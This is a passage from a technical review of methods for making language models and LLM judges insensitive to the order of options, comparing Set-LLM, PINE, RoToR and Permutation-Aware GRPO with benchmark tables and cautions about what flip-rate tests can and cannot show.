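Without step 4, the model has no information about which words belong together. Suppose one prompt lists "Paris is great" and "London is awful", and another lists "Paris is awful" and "London is great". In both, the two cities share a position and so do the two adjectives, so the prompts are equivalent inputs. After step 4, the model can use only the city in the same sentence when it processes "great".

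A model needs retraining to work with these changes. The table shows how Gemma 2B did on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, after training on similar questions:

| Version | Average accuracy over all orders | Right in every order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| After steps 1 and 2 | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| After steps 1 to 3 | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| After all four steps | 57.8% | 57.8% |
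| Ordinary model, extra general training | 56.3% | 26.9% |
| All four steps, extra general training | 65.0% | 65.0% |

Steps 1 and 2 alone reduce the flip rate to zero. The resulting model would pass any order test, but it treats each question as an unordered collection of words and scores 32%, where guessing would score 25%.

The full method did much better. Across five models with up to 8 billion parameters and four benchmarks, Set-LLM was more accurate than the ordinary model in 18 of 20 comparisons. It also beat a majority vote over many orders in 16 of the 20. The gain was smaller for stronger models. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose only from 83.0% to 84.1%, below the 85.3% reached by a majority vote.

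Egressy and Stühmer describe Set-LLM as "maintaining the runtime of the original model". Gemma 2B took 365 seconds to answer the ARC-Challenge questions with Set-LLM, 358 without it and 8,621 with a vote over all 24 orders. The retraining took about three hours on one high-end chip. Set-LLM also needs 32-bit arithmetic to guarantee identical answers, because rounding errors depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. That is slower than the usual 16-bit arithmetic, but the timings don't include this slowdown because every version used 32 bits.

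### PINE and RoToR

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PINE, a method that requires no retraining and lets the model use the other options when it processes each one. PINE replaces the order in the prompt with one based on content. For each option, PINE calculates how relevant the others are to it, ignoring position. It then treats that option as last in the list and places the most relevant others nearest to it.

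On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, PINE raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy from 76.0% to 77.4% overall, and from 78.9% to 87.6% on reasoning questions. The starting figures, which come from pairs in random order, look too low. Accuracy with random order should be about halfway between accuracy with the right answer always first and accuracy with it always second. On reasoning questions those figures were 87.8% and 80.3%, so the halfway point is about 84%. Measured from there, PINE gains 3.5 points instead of 8.7, and its gain on the full set almost disappears. PINE took about twice as long as normal to judge pairs and eight times as long to read 20 documents, although Wang and colleagues hadn't optimised their code.

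*RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler variant of PINE that sorts the options once by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, and arranges them in a circle. The model processes each option as if it came last, with the others before it in the order of the circle. With 30 documents, this took 43% less time than PINE. It also avoids the ties that occur in PINE, whose relevance scores for 30 documents had only about 17 distinct values on average. When scores tie, the original order can affect the result.

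The table compares methods that need no retraining, all run on Llama-3.1-8B. In the first test, one of 30 documents contained the answer, and the researchers placed that document at seven positions. Set-Based Prompting isolates the options much as Set-LLM does.

| Method | Accuracy by position, 30 documents | MMLU, average over shuffled orders |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 51.5–55.6% | 65.5% |
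| Set-Based Prompting | 14.1% at every position | 31.6% |
| PINE | 53.7–54.8% | 63.6% |
| RoToR | 59.0–59.5% | 62.8% |

RoToR helped with documents but lowered accuracy on MMLU by almost three points. Yoon and colleagues attribute the drop to questions where the order does matter, such as those with "none of the above" as the last option. They therefore ran the ordinary model alongside RoToR and took the more confident answer, with a bonus for the ordinary model. Accuracy recovered to 65.7%, but the order effect returned, with 68.5% in the original order and 65.1% in reverse.

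Sorting can also hide an order effect without removing it. When the researchers sorted the 30 documents in reverse alphabetical order, RoToR's accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. The model was still responding to order, but shuffling the input can't reveal this because RoToR sorts the documents again. Similarly, putting the two answers in alphabetical order before every call would give an ordinary judge a flip rate of zero. A judge that favours the first answer would then consistently favour the one that comes first alphabetically.

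### Rewarding agreement

The training route leaves the architecture alone. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, start from GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In ordinary GRPO, a model answers the same prompt several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Each answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

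(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO trains a judge by comparing each verdict's reward with the average reward in its group. Suppose the judge always picks the first of two answers. Its verdicts all get the same high reward when the better answer comes first, and the same low reward when it comes second. If each order forms its own group, every reward equals its group's average, so the judge learns nothing. Permutation-Aware GRPO puts both orders in one group, so the wrong verdicts' rewards fall below the average and training discourages those verdicts.

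The method presents each pair in both orders, or each set of four options in five orders (the four rotations and one reversal), and samples eight responses per order. A response earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, with small adjustments for length and format. For pairs, it also earns +1 if it agrees with a matched response from the other order and −1 if it disagrees. For four options, it earns the same +1 or −1 depending on whether it matches the group's most common answer.

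The reward for correctness matters because a judge can earn the agreement reward by making the same mistake twice. For a matched pair of verdicts, the rewards are:

| Verdicts | Agreement reward only | Agreement and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | +1 each | +2 each |
| Both wrong | +1 each | 0 each |
| One right, one wrong | −1 each | 0 for the right one, −2 for the wrong one |

If a model is rewarded only for agreement between orders, a stable mistake scores the same as a stable right answer. Adding an equally weighted reward for correctness makes the right answer score higher, but a stable mistake still scores 0, above the average of −1 for a verdict that flips with the order. If the agreement reward instead has weight λ, a stable mistake scores λ − 1 and a flip averages −λ, so the mistake scores higher whenever λ is above ½.

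Zheng and colleagues used a weight of 1 and also tried ½ and 2. On MT-Bench, raising the weight from ½ to 2 increased Llama-3.1-8B's consistency from 86.4% to 88.6% and lowered its accuracy from 78.0% to 76.5%. These changes are small but in the direction expected from the arithmetic.

They tested three models on four judging benchmarks and three multiple-choice exams. Averaged over all seven, the gains over ordinary GRPO, in percentage points, were:

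| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.7 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

For pairs, consistency is the share that get the same verdict in both orders, and consistent accuracy is the share that get the right verdict in both. For exams, consistency is the average share of the 24 orders that give the most common answer, and consistent accuracy is how often that answer is right.

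The three measures don't always improve together. On JudgeBench, Qwen3-32B was one point more consistent but two points less accurate than with ordinary GRPO. When the researchers added only the agreement reward to ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B became more consistent on all seven benchmarks and less accurate on five. Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 points, so the correctness reward seems to have prevented most of the possible harm, though the researchers didn't train a model on agreement alone for comparison.

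### What a low flip rate is worth afterwards

The MT-Bench results for Llama-3.1-8B show how the remaining errors change. The last column is the difference between the two before it:

| Version | Accuracy | Same verdict in both orders | Right in both | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no written reasoning | 59.6% | 25.2% | 22.2% | 3.0% |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 68.7% | 68.2% | 58.0% | 10.2% |
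| Permutation-Aware GRPO, no reasoning | 75.1% | 85.5% | 69.3% | 16.2% |
| Permutation-Aware GRPO, with reasoning | 77.6% | 88.0% | 71.7% | 16.3% |

When this judge answered without written reasoning, training cut its error rate from 40% to 25%. Pairs whose verdict flipped with the order accounted for 37 of the 40 percentage points before training, but only about 7 of the 25 afterward. Discarding every flipped verdict would have removed almost all of the untrained judge's errors but left most of the trained judge's.

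A model with an invariant architecture can have a flip rate near zero even when its accuracy is low. Amit (2026), in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, isolated the options from one another in a version of Qwen3-4B and trained it on 250,000 decisions. On new examples from the same sources, its accuracy was 95.6% and its flip rate was 0.18%. On decisions from other sources, its accuracy dropped to 83.8% overall and 28.6% where there were eight options, but its overall flip rate was only 0.44%. The flip rate may also fail to reveal a drop in accuracy in an ordinary model. When Gemma 3 1B was tested without isolated options on unfamiliar data, its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 80.4%, while its flip rate went from 8.3% to 7.5%.

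A model can become more consistent while becoming much less accurate. In one test, Cheng and colleagues put the question either before or after the picture. Making LLaVA treat the two orders as interchangeable raised the share of questions it answered the same way in both from 58% to almost 100%, but accuracy fell from 54% to 36%. Training the altered model to imitate the original model's answers raised accuracy to 48%.

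Order tests remain useful for checking that the invariance works. A changed verdict from a model that should be invariant points to rounding errors, tied scores or a bug. Egressy and Stühmer found that an ordinary model's answer was usually more likely to be right when more orders agreed on it. An invariant model gives the same answer in every order, so testers can't use this agreement to measure confidence. The model's probabilities or a comparison with another model may still provide some of that information. On ARC-Challenge, Set-LLM agreed with the ordinary model's majority vote on only 68% of questions, so at least one of them was wrong on the other 32%.

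### Testing a change the model hasn't trained on

There is little evidence that training on option order makes a model more consistent under other changes. Zheng and colleagues found that on PreferenceBench, the trained Llama gave the same verdict on 87% of pairs when the answers' letters and positions changed together, as in training, but on only 63% when just the letters changed and 67% when just the positions did. They report no such figures for the untrained model, so training may still have helped.

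They also rewrote the judge's instructions and found that its preference for particular letters stayed low. But the new instructions told it to ignore order and labels, and they didn't check whether the rewriting changed individual verdicts. They also didn't test reworded answers, padded answers or pressure from a user.

An order test used as evidence should therefore differ from the ones used in training. If a developer trained a judge on swapped pairs of answers, a low flip rate on new pairs shows that the training worked, but a tester looking for remaining errors should reorder something else, such as the evidence passages or the grading criteria. The same applies if the developer used flip rates to select the training questions, as Zheng and colleagues did, or to choose between versions of a model. An outsider usually can't tell whether a closed model's low flip rate comes from good judgment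 or from such training, so developers should publish which reorderings they used. A partner test, which makes an edit that should change the verdict, also helps expose a judge that has merely learned to give the same verdict after any edit.
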